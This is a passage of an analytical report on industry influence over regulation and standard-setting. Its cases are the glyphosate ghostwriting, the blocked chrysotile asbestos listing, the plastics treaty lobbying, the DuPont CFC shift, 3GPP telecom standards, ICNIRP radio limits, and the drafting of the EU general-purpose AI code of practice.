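Chemical companies have nothing like the drug industry's seats at ICH, but they can still influence the studies that governments read before deciding on a rule. If the decision requires consensus, they may need only one government's support to block it. The weedkiller glyphosate illustrates the first route, and chrysotile asbestos the second.

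### Glyphosate and the ghostwritten review

Glyphosate is the active ingredient of Roundup, which Monsanto introduced in 1974. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC found limited evidence that it causes cancer in people, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence that it does in laboratory animals. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. The joint WHO and UN expert meeting on pesticides, which Vettorazzi had once secretly tried to influence on CORESTA's behalf, concluded in 2016 that it was unlikely to cause cancer through diet. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Chemicals Agency also did not classify it as a carcinogen.

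The assessors were partly answering different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all (a hazard), while the joint meeting asks whether it is likely to do so at the doses people receive (a risk). If a chemical causes tumours in rats that eat 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and people eat a ten-thousandth of that, it could be a hazard but pose a negligible risk. But the two European agencies also assessed the hazard, so this explains only part of the split. The assessors also used different evidence, because IARC considers only publicly available studies, whereas regulators also rely on unpublished studies by manufacturers, which must by law pay for safety tests.

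Monsanto also influenced the published literature. In 2000 three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, published a review that found no evidence that Roundup caused cancer. Lawsuits against Monsanto later revealed a February 2015 email in which an employee suggested saving money on a new review by having the company write parts of it. Outside experts would "just edit & sign their names so to speak", and the employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way, according to California Insider's *Journal Retracts Paper Often Cited in Saying Roundup Ingredient Glyphosate Is Safe*.

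The email became public in 2017, but the journal did not retract the review until late 2025, after a formal request from Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand who had studied the paper's influence. Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* quotes him as saying that people had long treated the review as an independent, authoritative summary. Nestle (2026) lists the reasons for the retraction, which include possible undisclosed payments from Monsanto and uncertainty over which parts Monsanto employees wrote. In July 2026 a group of toxicologists called on the journal to reverse its decision (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*).

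The email is strong evidence of hidden authorship, though it is one employee's loosely worded recollection of events 15 years earlier. It doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. The review summarised other people's studies, and its retraction doesn't change the quality of those studies. Readers have lost an apparently independent opinion. A regulator who relied on Monsanto's own studies and was then reassured by the review may have counted the company's view twice.

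Studies of people who use glyphosate are better evidence on its safety, but their results conflict. A 2018 US government study of about 54,000 pesticide applicators found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A 2019 analysis combined that study with five others and found a 41 percent higher risk among the most heavily exposed. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that glyphosate is safe when used as directed, according to ScienceAlert's *Retracted the Monsanto Backed Paper That Told Us Roundup Was Safe*.

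The case for capture is also incomplete, because it would require showing that a regulator would have decided differently without the review, and the main agencies had access to many of the underlying studies. The method still deserves attention because it is almost the reverse of overwhelming regulators with information. Few officials have time to read hundreds of toxicology studies, so a 49-page summary with three respected names on it can be more useful to a company than another thousand pages of data.

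### Chrysotile asbestos and the consensus rule

The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, governs international trade in hazardous chemicals but does not ban them. When the parties add a chemical to Annex III, each government states whether it will accept imports, and exporting countries must make sure their companies comply with that decision. A committee of experts recommends chemicals for listing, but the Conference of the Parties (COP) must approve each one by consensus.

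Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer, as do the other types of asbestos, which are already on the list. Unlike them, it still has a large market, mostly for roofing sheets and pipes in developing countries. The expert committee found that it met the criteria for listing, and most governments at the 2006 COP wanted to add it. Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia and Ukraine objected, so the proposal failed.

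Countries have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention since then. In 2011, a UN spokesman named Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine and Vietnam among the objectors (Insurance Journal, 2011). Two years later, campaigners blamed India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, according to The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos*. A handful of countries blocked the listing again in 2017 (Chemistry World, *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*). Before the 2025 COP, *Council Decision (EU) 2025/860* (Council of the EU, 2025) supported listing chrysotile and several other chemicals because they met all the criteria. The parties added two pesticides that year but could not agree on chrysotile or seven other entries.

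A government can delay a listing by objecting, without winning the argument. When five Latin American countries opposed listing formulations of the weedkiller paraquat in 2025, the COP recorded that it had not finished considering the matter and moved it to the next meeting's agenda (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The objectors can delay it again at that meeting.

Consensus is very hard to reach when many states take part. Suppose 160 governments are deciding whether to list a chemical, and each has only a 2 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98 to the power of 160, or about 4 percent. If three quarters of the votes were enough, as they are for the tobacco treaty when consensus fails, it would take 41 objections to block the listing, so a company that wanted to stop it would have to persuade dozens of governments instead of one.

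Campaigners said in 2013 that the asbestos industry had "hijacked" the convention. The pattern of objections to listing chrysotile gives this claim some support. Russia and Kazakhstan are major producers, Zimbabwe had a mining industry, and India and Vietnam have factories that turn imported chrysotile into building materials. The clearest evidence comes from Canada, which exported chrysotile from Quebec. Its federal government helped fund the Chrysotile Institute, which promoted the mineral abroad. In September 2012 a new Quebec government said it would cancel a loan meant to reopen a mine, and within days the federal government announced that Canada would stop opposing the listing.

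Canada's change of position suggests that it had been protecting its mines, but it may have done so for the jobs there, without much lobbying. On the stricter test of capture, the outcome fell short of the treaty's aim in the way the industry wanted, and the link to production is clear. The evidence that companies' actions changed each government's position is much weaker.

Consensus is usually defended on the grounds that governments are more likely to follow rules they have accepted. This is a good reason not to impose a costly ban on an unwilling state, but a weaker reason to require consensus for listing chrysotile, because listing would mainly help importing countries make an informed choice. Those countries can still ban chrysotile on their own, but the objectors have withheld a warning and a procedure that would be most useful to governments with few toxicologists or customs officers.

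### Counting lobbyists at the plastics talks

Governments have been negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution since 2022. The Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), a legal campaign group, has counted the fossil fuel and chemical industry lobbyists at most sessions.

| Session | Lobbyists counted by CIEL |
|---|---|
| Second, 2023 | 104 |
| Third, 2023 | 143 |
| Fourth, 2024 | 196 |
| Fifth, 2024 | 220 or 221 |
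| Resumed fifth, August 2025 | 234 |

The count for the second session comes from GPS Daily's *Oil industry presence surges at UN plastic talks*, and the counts for the next three sessions come from Inter Press Service. CIEL's *Fossil Fuel and Petrochemical Lobbyists Overrun Plastics Treaty Negotiations INC-5.2* (2025) gives the count for the last session, and gives 221 for the session before it.

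CIEL searches the UN's lists of participants for people who have disclosed a connection to these industries. It probably misses some, because lobbyists may attend as members of national delegations or through trade associations and think tanks that do not reveal their funders, as The Independent notes. The count could also overstate the industry's influence, because someone on the list may have come only to listen, and the numbers do not show how fast attendance by other groups grew. The industry replied, also in The Independent, that it had 136 delegates compared with about 1,500 participants from nongovernmental organisations.

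Attendance doesn't measure influence, though both sides treat it as if it does. A participant list can show who had access to a meeting, but not whether a delegate changed position after talking to a lobbyist, or whether the important conversation took place months earlier in a ministry.

The main dispute in the plastics treaty talks is over limits on production. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported on 5 December 2026 that about 100 countries want the treaty to address production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. The talks will resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and the chair, Julio Cordano, has written an "aid to negotiations" to prepare for them. It includes optional wording that would exclude production, or levels of production, from the treaty. The document also states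 that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives", though Cordano says this does not refer to plastic products.

Environmental groups accuse Cordano of favouring the plastics industry. America's Plastic Makers, a trade association, called the document a positive procedural step but opposes its optional wording on phasing out products that contain harmful chemicals. Cordano replied that he had to include the views of every country. One of his critics, Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, said the text "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list", which is a complaint about governments. Saudi Arabia has its own interest in protecting plastics production, because plastics use oil. Excluding companies from the talks might therefore leave the main obstacle in place.

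Closed meetings don't solve the problem either. Some supporters of a strong treaty complained in 2026 that the informal talks had shut them out (Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*). A company that loses its observer status can still lobby a friendly energy ministry, but a campaign group may have no other way to follow the negotiations.

### A science panel without a conflict-of-interest policy

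In June 2025, governments set up the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution to assess evidence for policymakers, much as the IPCC does for climate change. They left its conflict-of-interest policy as a draft. An early version, UNEP's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023), shows how such a policy could work.

Candidates for the panel's leading bodies, and experts who write or edit its reports, would fill in a form about their jobs, investments, research funding and other relevant interests. A committee of 14 would review the forms, with six members from the panel's Bureau, six from its expert committee and two legal specialists. Somebody with a conflict could sell the investment that caused it or withdraw from the relevant discussion. If neither was possible, the person could not take part. The committee could make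 an exception for an author who could make a "unique contribution", if it judged the conflict manageable and published its reasons.

The draft distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias. A toxicologist who owns shares in a pesticide's manufacturer has a conflict, while one who has argued for 20 years that the pesticide is dangerous has a strong opinion, which the panel would balance by choosing other authors who disagree. The distinction is sensible because without it the panel might have to reject everyone who knew enough to have an opinion.

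The 2023 draft disclosure policy covered only current interests, so a scientist who had left a chemical company the month before would not have had to declare that job. The forms would have stayed confidential, and the secretariat would have destroyed them after five years. IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026) shows that governments were still considering changes to a later draft. IPEN, a network of campaign groups, wants the policy to cover the past four years and the panel to publish the disclosures. It also wants to remove a phrase that would let experts decide for themselves which interests are "significant and relevant".

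Companies could also influence the panel by funding it. The panel's founding document bars donors from attaching conditions to their contributions or using them to steer its work. A proposed financial rule, which IPEN supports, would also prevent private contributions from exceeding public ones.

None of this was in force by December 2026. The panel's first plenary, in February, adjourned without agreeing on its rules of procedure or adopting an agenda. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) said it was unclear whether to blame geopolitics, entrenched economic interests or a wish to hold back research on pollution. Ninety members and the EU attended an informal meeting in Bangkok in October to discuss the rules, but the plenary has not resumed (Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*).

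Even a strict policy would leave both of the routes described above partly open. A disclosure form covers the panel's own authors, not the people who really wrote the papers they cite, so it would not have exposed Monsanto's part in the 2000 review. The panel would need to ask who funded and wrote important studies and, where possible, ask for their raw data. Governments have also agreed that the panel will decide matters of substance by consensus, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) records. Some argued that voting on science would undermine its legitimacy, which is a fair concern, but consensus could let a few exporting countries delay an assessment as they have delayed the listing of chrysotile.

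### Why DuPont changed sides

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of an industry coming to support limits on its own product. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the world's largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health. It then spent about a decade opposing most regulation, arguing that the evidence was insufficient.

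DuPont changed its position on CFCs in two steps. In September 1986 it backed international limits. A year later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998, but DuPont resisted going further. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive told US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

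Substitutes alone cannot explain the timing, though they are often given as the reason. DuPont had identified promising ones in the 1970s, but nobody wanted to buy them at their price, and the company largely stopped work on them around 1980, when new US rules looked unlikely.

Suppose a kilogram of CFC costs $2 and a kilogram of the substitute costs $6. A refrigerator manufacturer will not choose the substitute while its competitors use CFCs, so a chemical company that switches alone will lose its customers. If every country restricts CFCs, the manufacturer has to buy the substitute. A refrigerator that needs a quarter of a kilogram then costs only $1 more, and the chemical company can sell a more expensive product that fewer rivals know how to make.

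The prospect of regulation explains the first step better. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and by 1986 an environmental group's lawsuit had forced the Environmental Protection Agency to set a timetable for deciding on further controls. DuPont faced the possibility of strict rules at home while its European competitors continued as before. An international limit would bind those competitors too, and the protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside it made it harder for companies to escape the limit by moving production.

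Scientific evidence probably mattered most in March 1988. On 15 March, between the letter to the senators and DuPont's announcement, an international panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. The substitutes and regulations had changed little in those few weeks. But the report also made stricter rules and lawsuits more likely, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same announcement.

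DuPont could afford to change its position on CFCs because they brought in about $600 million a year, only around 2 percent of its revenue, and the company had the laboratories and factories to compete in the new market for substitutes.

### When an industry will accept limits

The comparison with asbestos suggests that an industry is most likely to support restrictions when it has something else to sell and expects regulation anyway. A chrysotile mine cannot produce a safer fibre, and its owners have little reason to seek a compromise on listing while one friendly government can block the decision. Consensus rules may therefore both stop individual proposals and remove the threat of regulation that might lead companies to negotiate.

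Companies are more likely to accept a rule if it also binds their competitors, and if the evidence is strong enough that continued resistance could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. Evidence alone has not ended resistance to regulating chrysotile, whose dangers are at least as well established as those of CFCs were in 1988.

Companies in the same supply chain may also want different rules. Many firms that used CFCs had no particular reason to prefer them over substitutes, and their engineers helped identify workable substitutes while serving on the Montreal Protocol's technical panels. In the plastics talks, consumer goods companies such as Unilever have called for binding global rules, while plastic producers oppose limits on production. Rule-makers who need industry expertise can look first to companies that would not lose their main business if the rule succeeded.

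A chemical producer or AI company that supports a limit still has a conflict of interest. Once governments began phasing out CFCs, DuPont had a stake in how long they would allow the substitutes. Some substitutes, the HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though much less, and producers argued for keeping them on the market for decades. Others, the HFCs, did not harm ozone but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed to cut them only in 2016.

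## Standards written by the companies that will use them: telecommunications

A phone bought in Seoul works in São Paulo because the companies that make phones and networks have agreed on how the two communicate. They reach most of these agreements in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which has written the main standards for mobile networks since 3G. Companies draft nearly all of the text in 3GPP, chair the groups and vote on the result, whereas drug companies share ICH with regulators. Many of the companies in 3GPP are competitors, so each has a reason to stop the others from shaping a standard to their own advantage.

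### How 3GPP writes a standard

3GPP is a collaboration between seven standards bodies from China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Under working procedures that took effect in January (3GPP, 2026), a company can become a 3GPP member if it belongs to one of these bodies and commits to contributing to the work and using the results as far as feasible.

Members send written proposals, called contributions, to a working group. According to RCR Wireless, several companies usually propose different solutions to the same problem. The group debates them until it reaches a consensus. An editor from one of the members then writes a draft from the agreed ideas, and the group revises it over several meetings. A larger group approves the specification, and the seven bodies turn it into their own standards.

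If consensus fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71 percent of the votes cast. Each member has one vote, but a large company may have many subsidiaries that are also members. 3GPP therefore capped each corporate group at 16 votes in 2023, with no more than eight through any one of the seven bodies. It built the caps into its voting software the following February (3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*). If members cast 100 votes, 30 against are enough to block a proposal, so two groups voting at their caps can block one without other support, but a single group cannot.

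Working groups elect their chairs for two years. A candidate needs a letter of support from an employer that has a stake in the outcome, but must act impartially once elected. The chair judges whether the group has reached consensus and, if the group has to choose between two options, decides which one it votes on first. When three quarters of the members would accept either option to avoid a delay, the first one put to a vote wins. Members can appeal against a chair's ruling, and 30 percent of them can demand a secret ballot on dismissing the chair.

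People outside the industry have little part in 3GPP's work. A guest may attend for a limited time but may not speak or submit documents. Governments have more protection, because 3GPP must include any option that a country's regulations require, and its groups are not supposed to debate whether to include it.

### One state, one vote at the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 194 member states. Companies can join as "sector members", which lets them submit proposals, take part in the study groups that draft standards, and help approve routine technical standards. Only states have a formal vote, and standards with regulatory or policy implications need their approval. In practice the ITU works mostly by consensus, but its members do not always agree on whose consensus is required. According to an ITU transcript, delegates at one assembly had settled nearly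 all of a text except whether it should refer to consensus among the states and sector members present or consensus of the study group.

The ITU sets out what each new generation of mobile networks should achieve, and 3GPP's members base their submissions to the ITU on 3GPP specifications.

*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) argues that giving countries equal votes makes a body like the ITU very prone to lobbying and to "packing the vote". A country that makes no network equipment has the same vote as one that is home to several manufacturers, so a company can gain support by persuading ministries with little stake in the technology. Western companies prefer industry-led bodies, while Chinese companies have made more use of the ITU, so each side can accuse the other of venue shifting.

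### Why the wording is worth money

Companies care about the text of a standard partly because of standard-essential patents. ETSI, the European partner in 3GPP, calls a patent essential if it is technically impossible to make or use equipment that meets the standard without infringing the patent. The definition, as quoted by Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari, excludes "commercial" grounds, so a patent is not essential merely because the alternative would be expensive.

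Suppose there are two ways for a phone to recover data lost in transmission. One is free to use. Company A has patented the other, which saves manufacturers 1 cent per phone. Without a standard, A cannot charge more than 1 cent, because manufacturers would switch to the free method. If a standard requires A's method, they can no longer switch, and A might charge 10 cents. On a billion phones a year, A's income would rise from at most $10 million to $100 million. The invention is no better than before, so the other $90 million a year comes from the wording of the standard.

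Standards bodies try to limit this by asking participants to disclose such patents and license them on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but companies have spent years in court over what counts as reasonable.

### Patents timed for meetings

Kang and Bekkers (2015), in *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, found that many companies apply for patents of low technical merit just before a standards meeting, then send the inventors to negotiate the patented technology into the standard. An earlier version, *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards* (2013), uses data on the first 77 meetings for two mobile standards, W-CDMA (3G) and LTE (4G), spanning more than 12 years, 939 participants and over 14,000 patents. Just before or during meetings, companies filed far more of the patents they later claimed as essential than they did at other times.

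The patents filed around meetings had considerably less technical value than the rest. Engineers working to deadlines might also finish real inventions just before meetings, but that harmless explanation would not explain the lower value. Filing around meetings was also concentrated in certain companies, above all those that both develop the technology and sell products using it, and those that had led the previous standard.

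*An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims* found a similar pattern when it compared patents that companies claimed were essential to W-CDMA with randomly chosen patents from the same years and technical fields. Companies were more likely to claim that a patent was essential if it was technically valuable, though the owner's involvement in writing the standard was a stronger predictor. But companies make these claims themselves, and those that attend the meetings may simply be better at spotting which of their patents apply.

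If the benchmark is a standard that works well at the lowest cost to users, these studies are fairly good evidence of weak capture. Companies acted deliberately, and some low-value technology probably entered the standards as a result. The studies do not show how much this raised phone prices.

### Alliances outside the committee

Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE make up about 1 percent of 3GPP's members but submitted 54 percent of written contributions between 2016 and October 2023, according to PYMNTS (2024). PYMNTS adds that carmakers and manufacturers of connected devices contribute little, although 5G affects them too.

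Companies also prepare their positions in industry consortia outside 3GPP. In *Competing Through Cooperation*, Leiponen (2008) followed 3GPP members over time to see whether joining these consortia gave them more influence. Because influential companies might also join more consortia, she used two outside events that changed companies' connections, a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms. Her results suggest that taking part in consortia led companies to contribute more to new specifications. Contacts made there also helped them get changes to existing specifications accepted. A 2006 version of the study found that companies already central to 3GPP's committees could gain further influence through such changes.

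These links may affect the technology itself. Delcamp and Leiponen (2012), in *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, studied 32 wireless consortia between 2000 and 2005 and found that companies connected through them were more likely to cite each other's patents in later essential patents. The companies may have been favouring their allies, or they may have been learning from each other and avoiding duplicate work. An open committee offers limited protection if its members have already agreed on the answer in a closed consortium. Leiponen advised policymakers to keep consortia open and their fees affordable for small companies.

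### How rivals restrain one another

Large companies hold most of the leadership posts as well. For *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) assembled more than 310,000 attendance records from 3GPP and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Between 2014 and 2017, the 20 companies that attended most supplied 52 percent of attendees at 3GPP meetings and 82 percent of the chairs.

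Baron and Kanevskaia tested whether people won these posts because of their employer by comparing new chairs with others who had attended the same group the previous year. Experience explained most 3GPP appointments. The researchers then followed people who changed employer, including those whose company was bought by another, since one engineer's chances of becoming a chair are unlikely to prompt a takeover. Moving to a leading company did not consistently improve people's chances at 3GPP, but it did at the IETF, where people formally take part as individuals. Asking experts to set aside their employers' interests may therefore be a weaker safeguard than balancing those interests openly.

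Funders of the research centre behind the study included Qualcomm and Intel, both of which are among the 20 companies. The result also depends on treating experience as a personal quality. New 3GPP chairs and their colleagues gain it by attending dozens of meetings at their employers' expense, which a small company or consumer group may not be able to afford. The study covers only who became a chair and doesn't examine what chairs did with the post.

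Still, no single company controls 3GPP. TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze* lists one group that had a chair from Huawei and vice-chairs from Ericsson and China Unicom after 3GPP's August 2025 elections. Most contributions from the largest contributors also fail to win approval. ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* (2024) reports that Huawei had submitted 95,411 contributions since 2016 and that 39 percent were approved, compared with 37 percent for both Ericsson and Nokia. Some rejected contributions may be early versions of ones that later passed, so these figures probably overstate how often rivals defeat each other's proposals.

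American officials have worried that Huawei's growing presence in standards bodies would let it shape standards to favour its own products. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* found that Huawei sent more people than any other company to 3GPP, the IETF and the group that writes Wi-Fi standards. In all three, however, Chinese participants made up a smaller share of the chairs than of all participants.

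Commercial rivalry slows agreement on standards. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) examines 2,601 drafts submitted to the IETF between 1993 and 2003, when companies were replacing academics as its main participants. To estimate how long approval would take without a commercial conflict, Simcoe used documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards. These go through the same review, but companies have little reason to fight over them. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time needed to agree on a standard, so the 30-point rise in participation added about eight months.

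Simcoe's model explains why the talks drag on. A company whose proposal has lost will accept the winner's only if

π + γb ≥ βV

where π is what the company gains from the winning standard, b is what the winner spends on a concession to it, γ is the fraction of that spending that actually benefits the loser, and βV is the present value of continuing to argue. Suppose the standard is worth $50 million to the loser and holding out is worth $60 million. The winner has to make up the $10 million difference. A cash payment would cost exactly that, but standards bodies discourage cash. If the concession is a clumsy technical compromise that wastes half of what it costs, the winner must spend $20 million, and may prefer to keep arguing too.

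The delay suggests that companies contest each other's proposals, but not that the resulting standards are better. The standards do work, though. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* cites an estimate that mobile industries earned almost $3.3 trillion in 2014, with 3G and 4G among the main reasons. Companies that write bad standards would struggle to sell phones, so their interests largely match those of users here. "Capture" describes some of the patents in these standards better than the standards as a whole.

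### Interests that rivals share

Competition protects outsiders only when what harms them would also harm at least one of the competitors. Suppose ten manufacturers each get one patented feature into a standard and charge 2 cents per phone for it. If they sell similar numbers of phones, the fees they pay each other roughly cancel out. A newcomer without patents pays 20 cents on every phone. None of the ten has much reason to object to the others' features as long as the others accept its own.

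Outsiders sometimes claim that companies have used chair positions to influence a standard in their favor, but this is difficult to prove. In 2011 TruePosition, an American company with a technology for locating phones, sued Ericsson and two other large 3GPP members. It alleged that their employees had used their positions as chairs to keep its technology out of the 4G standard. Baron and Kanevskaia note that the governing bodies of 3GPP and ETSI saw no breach of procedure.

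In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. These companies compete for contracts, but all of them gain if more cities buy such systems. Many of the governments that approve ITU standards are potential customers. The people the cameras film have no seat at the ITU, and human rights groups complained that hardly anyone with expertise in privacy or human rights attended the meetings.

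*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* notes that countries in Africa and Asia adopt ITU standards as regulatory policy, and trade law can give those standards more force. A specification that lists which facial features a system should store could therefore decide a privacy question that no parliament has debated. However, an ITU standard does not oblige any city to install cameras, and a common format could make it easier to change suppliers or test accuracy. The leaked proposals show what the companies wanted, but they are weaker evidence of capture because some governments wanted more surveillance anyway.

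### Who sets the limits on radio exposure

Mobile operators also share an interest in the limits on how much radio energy their masts and phones may emit. A much stricter limit could force all of them to build more masts at lower power, so no operator has an obvious reason to argue for one. Many countries base their limits on guidelines from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a small private scientific body registered in Germany. Its 2020 guidelines start from the level at which absorbed energy could cause harmful heating, 4 watts per kilogram averaged over the whole body. They set the limit for the public at a fiftieth of that, 0.08 watts per kilogram.

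ICNIRP has no company members, so its critics allege a less direct kind of influence. In a 2020 report, Klaus Buchner and Michèle Rivasi, then members of the European Parliament, argued that ICNIRP was too close to the industry to give independent advice. They pointed to members who had received industry funding for research. They also objected that members choose their successors and that nearly all members believe heating is the only proven harm.

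ICNIRP replies that it takes no money from industry, does not admit industry employees as members, and publishes its members' declarations of interests. It says it considers research on other effects but has not found convincing evidence of harm below its limits.

The science does not settle the dispute. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program reported clear evidence of heart tumours in male rats exposed to high levels of phone radiation. ICNIRP considered the study too flawed to justify new limits, partly because the unexposed rats had died earlier and so had less time to develop tumours. A 2024 WHO-commissioned review of studies in people found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, but its lead author, Ken Karipidis, was also a member of ICNIRP. In another review for WHO in 2025, Meike Mevissen and colleagues judged the evidence of heart tumours in male rats to be strong, relying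 partly on the study that ICNIRP had rejected.

Past research grants justify asking for full disclosure, but nobody has shown that they changed the limits. Scientists who believe that only heating matters may have reached that view from the evidence. Their shared opinion is closer to what the draft rules for the UN chemicals panel call bias than to a conflict of interest, and a ban on industry employees doesn't address it. ICNIRP could address it by letting an outside body choose some of its members, including scientists who disagree with the current limits, and by publishing their objections alongside its guidelines.

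## How the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted

The EU gave AI companies a smaller formal role in its code of practice for general-purpose AI models than telecoms companies have in their own standards, which they write and vote on. Independent experts wrote the code, and none of the participants voted on the text. But the companies that build the models met separately with the experts, and the code needed their signatures.

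The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If a model carries "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, and keep it secure. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these requirements, but it called for a code of practice to provide that detail by 2 May 2025 (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*). The Commission's AI Office could encourage outside groups to take part in the drafting but did not have to.

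*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, traces this arrangement to earlier lobbying. According to the investigation, technology companies helped to weaken the Act's binding duties on general-purpose AI in the final negotiations of December 2023, and legislators left important safeguards to a voluntary code instead. If so, the Act is an imperfect benchmark for judging the code, though it is still the clearest statement of what elected legislators wanted.

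### Thirteen experts and four texts

The AI Office called for participants in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code. The choice of experts was not obviously industry-friendly, since one chair, former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, had just published a book on the threat technology companies pose to democracy.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts published a first draft on 14 November, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. Participants could discuss each draft in the working groups and had two weeks to comment in writing. Representatives of the member states followed the work through the AI Board, a body set up by the Act.

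The experts missed the May deadline and published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures in it, divided into chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment that the code was an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act.

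### Who could speak to the drafters

Model providers attended the same meetings as everyone else and also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the separate workshops by pointing out that the code was mainly addressed to providers. Participants in the workshops could not reveal who had said what, but the AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to everyone involved in the drafting.

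Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation, published in April 2025, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. About 350 other organisations, including civil society groups, universities and smaller companies, had no access to the provider workshops, and the investigation's sources said that the AI Office did not distribute the minutes. In the larger meetings, these organisations could not unmute themselves. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were possible.

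In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". By headcount, this was true. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited to the provider workshops, which implies slightly more than 30 providers among nearly 400 approved organisations, or about 8 percent. But participants did not vote on the text. The thirteen experts decided what went into it, so explaining a problem to them directly mattered more than having another participant.

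The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson said that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own statement that providers would attend the workshops in addition to the general meetings.

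Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and many of the sources for its investigation are anonymous. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) makes similar criticisms, but the council was one of the investigation's sources, so this is not independent confirmation. No one disputes that the separate workshops took place, but the claims about missing minutes and restrictions on speaking rest on participants' accounts.

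The drafters had good reasons to talk to providers separately. They needed the providers' technical knowledge, and providers may be unwilling to discuss security weaknesses in front of hundreds of people, some of whom work for competitors. But neither reason justifies withholding a summary of the discussion from the other participants.

### The consultants

The AI Office hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to model providers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, while Wavestone was working on the code. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate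 members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and can comment on CEPS's research priorities.

These ties are conflicts of interest in the sense used here, since they could affect the consultants' work, but they do not necessarily breach EU rules. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, said that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that such ties are not automatically a conflict. He thought it important to know whether the consultants had declared the ties and whether the Commission had checked.

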